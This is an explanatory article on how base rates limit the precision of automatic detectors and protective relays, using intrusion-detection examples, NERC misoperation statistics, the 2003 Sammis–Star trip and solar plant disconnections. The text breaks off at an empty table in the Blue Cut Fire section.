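# Base rates, false alarms and automatic protective action in critical infrastructure

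## Why most alarms about rare events are false

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens the line's circuit breakers within a fraction of a second when the readings match those of a short circuit. Engineers call this kind of automatic disconnection or shutdown a trip. Similar equipment shuts down nuclear reactors, halts trains, takes solar plants off the grid and cuts suspect computers off from a network. These are all automatic responses, meaning actions that follow an alarm without human approval. The relay responds to a fault already in progress, but other systems make a preemptive response, acting on a warning before harm has occurred or anyone has confirmed it.

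Such a system can miss a real threat, or it can produce a false positive, or false alarm, and act when there is no threat. Because the protective action is drastic, a false alarm can do harm. A spurious, or unnecessary, trip can cut off the customers the relay exists to protect. False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. If a detector examines a hundred thousand harmless cases for each dangerous one, a tiny error rate on the harmless cases is enough to make most of its alarms false.

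### From error rates to precision

A detector's detection rate is the share of real threats or faults that trigger an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A manufacturer can measure both in advance by testing the detector on cases already known to be real or harmless. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real threats or faults, and it depends on where the detector is used. Someone who receives an alarm wants to know the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are true, which depends on the base rate as much as on the detector.

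*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical example to show how far apart these figures can be. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive, while 999,900 are healthy and 9,999 of those test positive too. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive are sick, so a patient with a positive result has about a 1% chance of having the disease. Most people guess far higher, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson admits that the answer surprised him too.

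The general formula follows from the same counting. Write p for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Out of N cases, N × p are threats, and D × N × p of them raise a true alarm. The other N × (1 − p) cases are harmless, and F × N × (1 − p) of them raise a false one. N cancels, which leaves

precision = (D × p) / (D × p + F × (1 − p)).

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that converts the probability of an alarm given a threat into the probability of a threat given an alarm. It is easier to use in terms of odds. If P is the precision, then

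P / (1 − P) = p / (1 − p) × D / F.

An alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by D/F. In the medical test, a positive result multiplies the odds by 99, but they start at 1 to 9,999 and so rise only to about 1 to 101.

### Two break-ins a day

Axelsson studied intrusion detection systems, which are programs that search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. In an earlier version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) writes that researchers around 1988 wanted detectors good enough to respond to intrusions unsupervised, and adds that much work still lay ahead.

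Axelsson's example is a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. The example assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The figure of ten records comes from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs, but the two intrusions a day are a guess, which Axelsson defends only as not unreasonable. Grouping the records by tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate stays the same.

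Suppose first that the detector catches every intrusion and errs on only 1 harmless event in 100,000. Precision is then 2/(2 + 1), about 67%. With a detection rate of 0.7, which Axelsson thought more realistic, it is about 58%. Worse false positive rates change the picture quickly:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if D = 1 | Precision if D = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
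| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

At this site, a detector that errs on 1% of harmless events would raise a thousand false alarms a day while finding two intrusions, so one alarm in 500 would be true. If each alarm disconnected a workstation, a site with forty would have every one disconnected about 25 times a day. Precision varies much less between the two columns than between the rows. For rare events, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, and raising the detection rate from 0.7 to 1 hardly improves it.

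When the detector raises no alarm, however, it is nearly always right, because nearly every event is harmless. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.998% of the time. Accuracy, the share of events a detector classifies correctly, is therefore a poor way to judge a detector of rare events.

Axelsson then compared the false positive rate he required, 1 in 100,000, with the rates in tests published at the time. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best came close, but the test with the strongest results used much the same background traffic for training and evaluation, and Axelsson suspected that this had inflated them.

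The problem that detectors had in 2000 remains. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for floods of traffic that aim to overwhelm a network. The detector is designed for operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. On one public benchmark, it missed 17 of 21,547 attack samples and raised 259 false alarms on 42,623 harmless ones, an accuracy of 99.57%. Almost 99% of its alarms were true, because a third of the samples were attacks. Real industrial traffic is almost entirely harmless. Alemayehu and colleagues calculate that if one sample in a thousand were an attack, only 14% of the detector's alarms would be true at the same setting. They call that setting "too loose for unattended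 use".

### When a doubtful alarm is still worth acting on

A system with low precision may still be right to act on its alarms, just as a fire brigade is right to respond even though many of its alarms are false. The decision depends on how the harm from a needless action compares with the harm that a justified one prevents.

Let C be the cost of a needless action, and let B be the harm that a justified action averts, after subtracting whatever the action itself costs. A fraction P of alarms is true and brings B; the remaining 1 − P costs C. Acting on alarms does better than ignoring them when P × B exceeds (1 − P) × C, which rearranges to

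P > C / (C + B).

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. If a needless shutdown costs as much as a justified one saves, at least half of the alarms must be true. If a justified shutdown saves a hundred times as much, one true alarm in 101 is enough.

Putting the odds form of Bayes' rule into this condition turns it into a limit on the detector:

F < D × (odds of a threat) × B/C.

If a threat has odds of 1 in 100,000, the detection rate is 0.9 and B/C is 100, automatic action breaks even at a false alarm rate of 0.9 × 0.00001 × 100, or 9 in 10,000. Ten million harmless cases come with 100 threats. The detector catches 90 of them, which saves 90 × 100 = 9,000 times the cost of a needless action. At the break-even rate, the harmless cases produce 9,000 needless actions, which cancel the gain, and 99% of the alarms are false.

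At Axelsson's site, with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 1%, disconnecting a machine at every alarm would be worthwhile only if an undetected intrusion did more than about 700 times the damage of a needless disconnection. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it would be worthwhile even if the intrusion did somewhat less damage than the disconnection.

The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but in practice the alternative is often to ask a person, and a fuller rule has to count that person's delays and mistakes. The rule also assumes that every needless action does the same harm, C. But C can grow steeply when many devices share a weakness, because a hundred power plants tripping by mistake in the same second may bring down the grid, while a single trip is only a nuisance. The permitted false positive rate is also proportional to the odds of a threat, which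 nobody knows precisely. If the threat in the worked example were ten times rarer than supposed, the permitted rate would fall to 9 in 100,000, and a system built to the old limit would do far more harm than good.

For this reason *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception with synthetic media, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of innocent interactions has a precision of 48% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack. By the same arithmetic, its precision is 8% if one in a thousand is an attack, and restoring it to about 48% would require cutting the needless interruptions tenfold. The paper also notes that a telephone callback before a large money transfer can tolerate more false alarms than the blocking of routine calls, and that checking only at such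 high-value moments raises the effective base rate. In areas well beyond fraud, a designer who cannot improve the detector can often choose a less disruptive response, or use the detector only where threats are more common.

### The threshold

Most detectors compute a score for each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but also more harmless cases that resemble them. Axelsson gives the example of a rule that anything with a large red nose is a clown, which finds every clown but also Rudolph the reindeer. The detection rate and the false positive rate are both 100% if the detector always raises an alarm and zero if it never does. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve.

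Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out where on the curve a detector should sit. Their traffic figures came from a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, which simulated a day on an Air Force base network with 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 sessions. The detector was similar to one that took part, and had five possible settings. Applied to that one day, the settings give these results:

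| False positives per 100,000 sessions | Detection rate | False alarms in the day | Intrusions caught, of 43 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 13 | 26 | 66% |
| 5 | 66% | 33 | 28 | 46% |
| 7 | 68% | 46 | 29 | 39% |
| 10 | 70% | 66 | 30 | 31% |
| 15 | 72% | 99 | 31 | 24% |

Ulvila and Gaffney assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, which makes the last row the best setting even though three-quarters of its alarms are false. The final step, from 10 to 15 false positives per 100,000, adds 33 false alarms and catches less than one further intrusion, so it is worthwhile only if a missed intrusion costs at least roughly 40 times as much as a needless response. The best setting therefore depends on the customer's costs and base rate, and a vendor who ships a detector with a fixed threshold has made an assumption about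 both.

The base rate can also make the detector useless. With the same ratio of 500, Ulvila and Gaffney find that below about 7 intrusions per 100 million sessions it is best to ignore every alarm, the same threshold that the break-even rule gives for the strictest setting. Above about 7 per 1,000, it is best to treat every session as hostile, whether or not there is an alarm. Their model favors the detector by assuming that the response to a true alarm is immediate and stops the intruder before any damage. If the response is late or only partly works, B is smaller, so fewer false alarms are tolerable.

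The trade-off from a stricter threshold varies widely between detectors. When Alemayehu and colleagues tightened theirs, precision at one attack per thousand samples rose from 14% to 79%, while the share of attacks missed rose from 0.08% to 0.11%. On a second benchmark, the same tightening left precision at 44%. A tenfold cut in false alarms may add very few missed attacks on one kind of traffic but still leave far too many false alarms on another. Operators can find out which applies only by testing the detector on traffic like that of their own site.

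Adding a second detector can produce combinations of detection and false positive rates that are not on a single detector's curve. If two detectors err independently and the system acts only when both raise an alarm, their false positive rates multiply. Two copies of the last setting in the table would together raise about two false alarms in 100 million sessions, but would catch only 52% of intrusions. Acting when either one raises an alarm would catch 92% but double the false positives, and for the Air Force traffic this cut the expected cost to less than a third. These results depend on the detectors erring independently. Two detectors with the same faulty setting make the same mistakes, an example of common-cause failure, and the second then adds nothing.

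### Per event, per hour or per alarm

"False alarm rate" has several meanings in the literature, sometimes within one article. Axelsson defines it as the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, and calls for a rate of 1 in 100,000. A page or so earlier, the same article refers to a false alarm rate of 50%, meaning the share of alarms that are false. Both usages are common, and confusing them can cause an error of several orders of magnitude.

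The false alarm rate of the detector that Alemayehu and colleagues built looks excellent per sample but absurd per hour. At its looser setting, the detector raises a false alarm on 0.61% of harmless samples. It makes 340 decisions a second, so it raises about 7,400 false alarms an hour. If one sample in a thousand is an attack, 86% of its alarms are false. At one decision a day, the same 0.61% rate would produce a false alarm every five or six months. The stricter setting lowers the hourly figure to 313, and grouping the alarms by source would lower it further.

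A rate per event also depends on what the analyst counts as one event. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, Axelsson's site has one false alarm a day if an event is a group of ten audit records and ten a day if it is a single record. Axelsson admits to having avoided this problem. A relay that measures a line continuously has no natural count of harmless cases. The North American grid regulator therefore divides misoperations, its term for needless, late or failed trips, by the number of times the protection systems operated. The result is closer to one minus precision than to a false positive rate, so comparing it directly with an intrusion detector's specification would be meaningless.

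An average false positive rate can also hide differences between kinds of traffic. Most of the false alarms in the 2026 test came from a few of the 17 traffic files, and once Alemayehu and colleagues allowed for this, the plausible range for the false positive rate ran from 0.16% to 1.78%. A site whose harmless traffic resembles those few files could get three times as many alarms as the headline figure suggests.

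In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies tell operators to learn what false positives and false negatives to expect from an AI system, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. The guidance sets no numerical limit.

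### Who gets to say no

Automatic systems differ in the role they give people between the alarm and the action. Some take no action until a person approves it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Others announce an action and go ahead unless a supervisor vetoes it within a set time. In a third group, which includes the protective relay, people have no role until the action is over. The FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), a human factors standard for US aviation, divides the range into ten levels, from a system that offers no help, through one that suggests a single course of action, to one that acts without human intervention.

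The FAA advises that where uncertainty and risk are high, automation should at most suggest a preferred action. CISA advises operators to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that when a system controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. The detector that Alemayehu and colleagues designed only raises alerts. It receives a copy of the traffic and cannot send commands to the controllers, and they say that any automatic response to its alerts would need its own hazard assessment.

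Protective relays conflict with the FAA's advice because they take risky actions on uncertain evidence without human approval. Relays act automatically because a short circuit can destroy equipment before an operator has finished reading the alarm, so waiting for approval would reduce B nearly to zero. When minutes are available, a person can reject some of the false alarms, which makes the actions more precise than the alarms behind them. That person also adds some delay and will reject some true alarms.

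Approval and veto differ most when the operator is not paying attention. A system that needs approval does nothing while the operator is absent or distracted, so the likely error is a missed threat. If the system acts unless vetoed, every action goes through, and the likely error is a spurious trip. At Axelsson's site, a false positive rate of 1% would produce an alarm every minute and a half, day and night, for a single security officer who probably has other duties. The officer could not examine the alarms properly under either arrangement, so choosing between approval and veto would in effect mean choosing between missed threats and spurious trips.

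## Protective relays on the North American grid

Relays open circuit breakers on the North American grid thousands of times a year, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) counts how often the relays operate incorrectly. NERC writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage networks of the United States and Canada, and works through six regional bodies. Its counts can be used to check the base-rate argument against real equipment.

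### From short circuit to open breaker

A short circuit, or fault, begins when a live conductor connects to the ground or to another conductor through something that should not carry current, such as a tree branch or the arc that lightning leaves across an insulator. The current suddenly rises to at least several times its normal value, and the voltage nearby drops.

Sensors on the line scale the current and voltage down to levels that electronics can handle. The relay samples both signals many times in each cycle, which in North America lasts a sixtieth of a second, and calculates their size and the angle between them. It compares the results with settings that an engineer has entered. If the readings match those of a fault, the relay closes a contact, and a battery in the substation sends current through the breaker's trip coil. The coil releases a mechanism that pulls the breaker's contacts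 apart, and an arc carries the current across the gap until the alternating current next passes through zero. On a high-voltage line the whole sequence usually takes 50 to 100 milliseconds. Many breakers then close again automatically after a pause, because most faults on overhead lines are flashovers that end once the current stops.

An overcurrent relay acts when the current exceeds a set value. A differential relay acts when the current entering a piece of equipment does not match the current leaving it. A distance relay, common on transmission lines, divides voltage by current to get an impedance, measured in ohms. During a fault, this impedance is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault. A typical 345-kilovolt (kV) line has an impedance of about 0.6 ohms a mile, so a fault 50 miles away gives a reading of about 30 ohms. With an ordinary load of 1,000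 amperes, the reading on the same line is about 200 ohms.

A distance relay usually has several zones. Zone 1 covers roughly the nearest 80% of the line and trips at once. It stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise trip the line for a fault on the next one. Zone 2 reaches a little beyond the far end and trips after a few tenths of a second. Zone 3 extends past the next line and has a delay of a second or more, so that it trips only if the relays or breakers closer to the fault have failed.

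No operator could approve a trip in the time available. A conductor heats up with the square of the current, so 20,000 amperes heat it 400 times as fast as 1,000. A nearby fault also prevents generators from delivering their full output, which can make them speed up and fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a few tenths of a second. An operator who needed ten seconds to read an alarm and press a button would take at least a hundred times as long as the relay and breaker. The human decision comes months or years earlier, when an engineer chooses the relay's settings. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) notes that modern relays trip circuits within milliseconds, and warns that the growing set of interrelated rules and algorithms in such devices makes the grid more complex to operate.

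### Dependability and security

Relay engineers judge relays by their dependability and security. A dependable relay trips whenever it should, which corresponds to a high detection rate. A secure relay does not trip when it should not, which corresponds to a low false positive rate. Security in this sense has nothing to do with attackers. A design that improves dependability often weakens security, and vice versa.

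Relays at the two ends of a line can exchange signals under a blocking scheme or a permissive scheme. In a blocking scheme, a relay that detects a fault outside the line sends a signal that stops the far end from tripping. If the signal fails to arrive, the far end trips and needlessly takes a healthy line out of service. In a permissive scheme, each end trips at high speed only after the other end signals that it has detected the fault too. If that signal fails, zone 2 still clears a real fault, but late. White papers from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) connect misoperations of blocking schemes with faults outside the protected line, and rate them as more likely to cause several outages at once than misoperations with no fault present.

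Transmission owners mostly favor dependability. Important lines commonly have two sets of relays, and either set can open the breakers. This makes missed faults much rarer but needless trips more likely. Consistent with this, *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of the regulator's data, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation.

The *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, the regional grid body for the western United States and Canada, reports 53 misoperations against 1,223 protection system operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Six of the 53 were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. If the other 47 were all needless trips, about 96% of trips were justified, and relays failed to trip or tripped slowly in roughly one fault in 200.

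That precision is far above the 67% that Axelsson calculated for an intrusion detector with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Short circuits are also rare, but they change the readings so much that very few harmless conditions resemble them.

### The misoperation record

NERC's misoperation rate is the number of needless trips, late trips and failures to trip, with or without a fault, divided by the number of all protection system operations. In 2024 there were 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations, or 5.6%. The regional rates below come from NERC's counts.

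| Region | Operations, 2024 | Misoperations, 2024 | Rate, 2024 | Rate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest and Plains (MRO) | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Texas (Texas RE) | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| West (WECC) | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
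| All regions | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% | 6.4% |

The continent-wide fall in 2024 was statistically significant, but the regional figures for 2025 do not continue it. MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) gives 198 misoperations in 3,127 operations, or 6.3%, slightly more than the year before. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) puts the Texas rate at 6.0%, up from 4.6% in 2024. (NERC's counts for 2024 give 4.3%, so the rise may be a little larger or smaller depending on the data set.)

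The same errors look much rarer when counted per circuit. NERC counted about 30,000 transmission circuits above 100 kV in 2024. Even if every misoperation that year had been on a line, the average circuit would have one every 28 years at that year's rate. This figure is useful for estimating how often a line will go out for no reason, but deciding how far to trust a particular trip requires the error rate per relay operation.

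The longest regional series comes from ReliabilityFirst, the reliability body for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) reports that misoperations in the region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Between 2020 and 2024, misoperations dropped by about a third while operations hardly changed, so fewer faults cannot explain that part of the fall. Most of that drop came between 2020 and 2022. ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) describe the misoperation rate as roughly constant since 2022 and note an increase in misoperations in 2025.

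ReliabilityFirst attributed 44% of misoperations from 2020 to 2024 to equipment, including failures of relays, communication links and the circuits that feed the relays. It attributed 39% to human performance and 17% to unknown or other causes. These are shares of the errors that happened, so they do not explain the decline. ReliabilityFirst believes its quarterly peer reviews of reported errors contributed to the improvement, but it has no comparison group.

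Human errors include wrong settings, faulty logic, design mistakes and what the industry calls as-left errors, in which technicians leave a test switch open after maintenance or load settings into the wrong relay. Any of these errors can go unnoticed until a disturbance exposes it. Incorrect settings are the most common cause of misoperations in the region and have been increasing since 2023. Misoperations with no known cause are a particular worry because the defect is still there. ReliabilityFirst also warns that crews under pressure to restore power often re-energize equipment before diagnosing the trip, and that the same misoperation then happens again.

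### Fewer faults, higher rates

Some needless trips occur during a fault, when a relay opens a healthy line because of a short circuit on a neighboring one. Others occur without a fault, for instance when a relay fails. MRO found that the number of misoperations without a fault does not vary with the number of correct operations. These misoperations therefore raise the misoperation rate most in seasons with few faults, when relays have few chances to operate correctly.

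To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that relays in a hypothetical region correctly clear 1,000 faults in a stormy summer quarter and 250 in a calm winter quarter.

| | Summer quarter | Winter quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trips | 1,000 | 250 |
| Needless trips, if their number is constant | 40 | 40 |
| Share of trips that are needless | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| Needless trips, if 20 are constant and the rest are 2% of correct trips | 40 | 25 |
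| Share of trips that are needless | 3.8% | 9.1% |

The relays are equally good in both quarters, yet the share of trips that are needless more than triples from summer to winter if the number of needless trips is constant. If half of the summer's needless trips depend on faults, the share more than doubles. The relays' precision is lower in winter only because there are fewer faults to detect.

ReliabilityFirst reports higher misoperation rates in the first and fourth quarters, which it attributes to fewer protection system operations, with less lightning and less trouble from vegetation toward the end of the year. Between 2020 and 2024, the annual rate ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% on 138 kV equipment, which makes up about 48% of the region's line mileage, and from around 12% to 30% or more on 500 and 765 kV equipment, which makes up about 9%. ReliabilityFirst attributes this difference to the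 small number of operations at high voltage.

Small numbers probably account for much of the gap, but relays on 765 kV lines could also be worse, and the rate alone is not enough to rule that out. A count of needless trips per hundred miles of line per year would separate the two explanations. ReliabilityFirst is not very concerned about the high-voltage rate because the errors are few, and it would rather reduce the 138 kV count. That priority makes sense if all errors do similar harm, but a 765 kV line carries many times as much power as a 138 kV line, so each needless trip there matters more.

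In the Northeast, the misoperation rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024, as misoperations increased from 145 to 191 and operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559. If operations had stayed at their 2023 level, the rate would have been 10.9%, so the fall in operations accounts for at most a little over a third of the rise. NERC links that fall to favorable weather, better vegetation control and investment in equipment. About half of the region's misoperations happen without a fault, an unusually high share, which makes its rate sensitive to years with few faults. The additional misoperations had several causes, including flooding, repeat misoperations of equipment awaiting repair, and one company's change in what it reported.

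Generators have little exposure to weather, so their protection seldom operates and a single error can produce a high misoperation rate. One error at a plant with four operations in a year gives a rate of 25%. WECC has recommended the misoperation rate as a way to normalize for weather. The rate does this for errors that occur during faults, which vary with the number of storms, but for other errors it introduces a weather effect that the raw count does not have.

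### The Sammis–Star line, 14 August 2003

A needless trip usually does little harm because grid operators run the network so that it can lose any one line without failing. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, however, the grid in northern Ohio lost three 345 kV lines in about 35 minutes. The lines, which belonged to the utility FirstEnergy, sagged into trees that had grown too tall, although none was carrying more than its rated load. The contact caused real short circuits, and the relays correctly opened the lines. Power shifted to the parallel 138 kV lines, which overloaded and failed one after another.

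Shortly before 4:06 p.m., the 345 kV line between the Sammis power plant on the Ohio River and the Star substation near Akron tripped as well. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found no fault on the line. It was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the voltage was low. A distance relay divides voltage by current, so both conditions lowered its reading, which fell into zone 3. The relay then tripped the line, as its settings prescribed for a distant fault that had not been cleared.

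A heavy load can trip a line that has no fault, as in this example with rounded numbers for a generic 345 kV line. During a fault, the current lags the voltage by about 85 degrees, because a transmission line is mostly inductive. Under heavy load, the lag is perhaps 30 degrees. A common type of distance relay reaches farthest at the fault angle, and its reach at other angles shrinks with the cosine of the difference. A zone 3 that reaches 100 ohms for faults therefore reaches 100 × cos 55°, or about 57 ohms, for such a load. If the load keeps the measured impedance below that value for longer than the relay's delay, the relay trips the line.

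| Condition | Current (amperes) | Voltage (share of normal) | Reading (ohms) | Below 57 ohms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 1,000 | 100% | 199 | No |
| Heavy load, normal voltage | 3,000 | 100% | 66 | No |
| Moderate load, low voltage | 2,000 | 85% | 85 | No |
| Heavy load, low voltage | 3,000 | 85% | 56 | Yes |

Neither the heavy load nor the low voltage is enough by itself to cause this kind of needless trip. The two tend to occur together, however, when a grid has lost lines and the remaining ones have to carry more. A needless trip is therefore much more likely at such a time than at a random one, and that is also when losing another line would do the most harm.

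After the Sammis–Star line tripped, power surged along other routes, and zone 2 and zone 3 relays opened more lines across Ohio and Michigan. The cascade was largely complete within about seven minutes and left some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power. The task force described these relays as a common mode of failure that accelerated the spread. The relays were separate but had similar settings and responded the same way to the same overload, so this was a common-cause failure.

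The blackout might have happened even with better relay settings. Overloaded lines heat up and sag, so Sammis–Star might soon have touched a tree or been damaged if it had stayed in service. According to the task force's simulations, disconnecting customers who were using about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the trip would have prevented the cascade. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do that, but the alarm software in their control room had failed almost two hours earlier without their knowledge, and they did not understand how weak the grid had become. If the relay had not tripped the line, they would have had some extra minutes but did not know they needed them. The task force mainly blamed the utility's poor grasp of its own system, its neglect of tree trimming, and inadequate support from the organizations that oversaw the regional grid.

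### The relay-loadability rule

After the blackout, the task force asked for a review of zone 3 settings. NERC responded with a mandatory standard on relay loadability, meaning the load that a line can carry before its relays trip it, and federal regulators approved the first version in 2010. The standard, PRC-023, is now in its sixth version (Hargrave, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*).

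A line's owner can choose among several criteria. One is that the relays must not trip at or below 150% of the highest current that the line may carry for about four hours in any season. Another sets the limit at 115% of the 15-minute rating. The owner must do the calculation for a voltage of 85% of normal and a load angle of 30 degrees, roughly the stressed conditions in the last row of the table.

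Suppose the generic line has a four-hour rating of 2,000 amperes. Its relays must tolerate 3,000 amperes at 85% voltage, which gives a reading of 56.4 ohms. Dividing by the cosine of 55 degrees gives the longest zone 3 that the rule allows, about 98 ohms, so the 100-ohm setting is slightly too long. A higher rating shortens the reach allowed, so at 2,500 amperes the limit falls to 79 ohms.

The rule leaves short circuits to relays and overloads to operators because of the time each allows. A short circuit needs a response within a fraction of a second, but an overloaded conductor takes minutes to heat and sag, which is often long enough for an operator to reroute power or disconnect customers. The 2003 relays took that time away by treating an overload as a fault. The rule depends on operators knowing about the overload and acting on it, which did not happen in Ohio.

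Shorter zones also weaken dependability, because the relays no longer detect some distant faults. Engineers can recover part of the loss by preventing the relays from tripping only at combinations of impedance and angle that a load can produce, since faults usually have a much larger angle. They can also install a second set of relays, or a breaker-failure scheme, which opens the surrounding breakers when one fails to open. However, MRO singles out breaker-failure schemes and the differential relays on substation busbars, where many lines meet, because an event can become much more severe if they operate needlessly or fail to operate.

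More than twenty years after the blackout, NERC is still working on how to apply the rule. NERC (2026) reported in July that guidance to clarify the rule's criteria was awaiting approval by a technical committee. Utilities report the causes of misoperations in categories that do not separate out trips on heavy load, so the published rates cannot show how many such trips the rule has prevented.

### When a missed fault is worse than a needless trip

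On an ordinary day, relay engineers have good reason to prefer a needless trip to a missed fault. A needless trip takes out a line that the grid can do without, often only briefly. If the relays miss a fault, current keeps heating the equipment until relays farther away clear it, and those usually disconnect several healthy lines along with the faulty one. WECC therefore rates failures to trip and slow trips as more severe than unnecessary trips. In an extreme case in 2024, recorded by ReliabilityFirst, an as-left error kept a protection system from disconnecting a generator from a 345 kV network during a fault, which could have damaged the generator.

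A prolonged fault also lowers the voltage over a wide area, which can cause solar plants and data centers to disconnect automatically. Missed faults are even more dangerous in fire-prone areas, so some utilities there set their local lines to trip on much weaker evidence.

The overall misoperation rate counts all these errors equally. WECC rated its misoperation indicator green for the last quarter of 2025 because the 4.3% rate was favorable, although the quarter had six failures to trip or slow trips, more than is typical.

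The break-even rule from the previous section shows how far the preference for tripping can go. Suppose that a justified trip averts ten times as much harm as an ordinary needless trip causes. The break-even precision is then 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, and relays that are right about 94% of the time could trip much more readily and still do more good than harm. But suppose also that one needless trip in 10,000 starts a blackout a million times as harmful as an ordinary needless trip. The average needless trip then does about 101 times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the break-even precision rises to 101/(101 + 10), or 91%, just below the relays' 94%.

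Both of those figures are guesses, and missed faults can also cause rare disasters. If those disasters raised the average harm that a justified trip averts from 10 to 1,000, the break-even precision would drop back to about 9%. Blackouts on the scale of 2003 are too rare to show which assumption is closer, but they do show that the harm of a false trip on an ordinary day is the wrong figure to use for a stressed grid. ReliabilityFirst notes that a misoperation on a stressed grid can lead to overloads, low voltage and instability that cut off customers.

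NERC now gives each misoperation an impact score between about 0.3 and 1, based on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of error. The generator that failed to trip in 2024 scored 0.94. The score does not account for how heavily loaded the grid was, so a needless trip of a line like Sammis–Star would score the same on a mild night with every other line in service as on the afternoon of 14 August 2003.

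## Solar plants and data centres that disconnect themselves

Utilities own the relays on their lines, and their engineers coordinate the settings so that the device nearest a fault acts first. Solar plants and data centers add many other devices that disconnect when voltage or frequency leaves a set range. Manufacturers and owners choose these devices' settings, mostly to protect the equipment behind them. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of data centers in Virginia switched from the grid to their own backup power within about 90 seconds of a line fault. Wharton (2026), an engineer at PJM, which runs the grid in the region, reported in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that no relay had misoperated.

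A device can disconnect as its settings prescribe and still harm the grid, because the harm depends on how many others disconnect at the same time.

### A hundred small trips or one large one

Suppose a region has 100 solar plants of 12 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of tripping needlessly whenever a nearby line has a fault. If the plants trip independently, the grid loses an average of 12 MW per fault, and the chance of losing ten or more plants at once is less than one in ten million. Now suppose all 100 plants use the same inverter with the same setting, which misreads one fault in 100 and trips every plant. The average loss is still 12 MW per fault, but the grid loses all 1,200 MW in one fault out of 100 and nothing in the rest.

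The false positive rate is 1% per plant per fault in both regions, so testing a single inverter would not reveal which region it was in. The harm differs because grid operators keep only enough generation in reserve to replace the largest single loss they plan for. A loss of 12 MW is within ordinary fluctuations, but a loss well beyond the reserve can lower the frequency until automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers. If harm grows with the square of the power lost, which is a crude assumption, the identical plants do about 50 times as much harm on average as the independent ones.

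This multiplies C, the harm from a needless action, in the break-even rule but leaves B unchanged. A setting that is right for one plant can therefore be wrong when a hundred plants use it, and an engineer working on a single plant has no obvious way to notice.

### The Blue Cut Fire, 16 August 2016

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current in step with the grid. To stay in step, the inverter tracks the grid's voltage wave. It uses the same measurement to estimate the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in North America.

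The Blue Cut Fire, which started in the Cajon Pass in southern California, spread toward five major transmission lines and caused 15 faults on them in one day. Relays cleared all the faults normally, but after four of them solar plants cut their output, by 1,178, 234, 311 and 30 MW, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The largest loss followed a short circuit between two conductors of a 500 kV line at 11:45 a.m., which the breakers cleared in 42 milliseconds. The plants' own controls stopped the output, for several reasons, although the fault had not cut any of the plants off from the grid.

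| What the inverters did | Power affected | Did the condition exist? |
|---|---|---|
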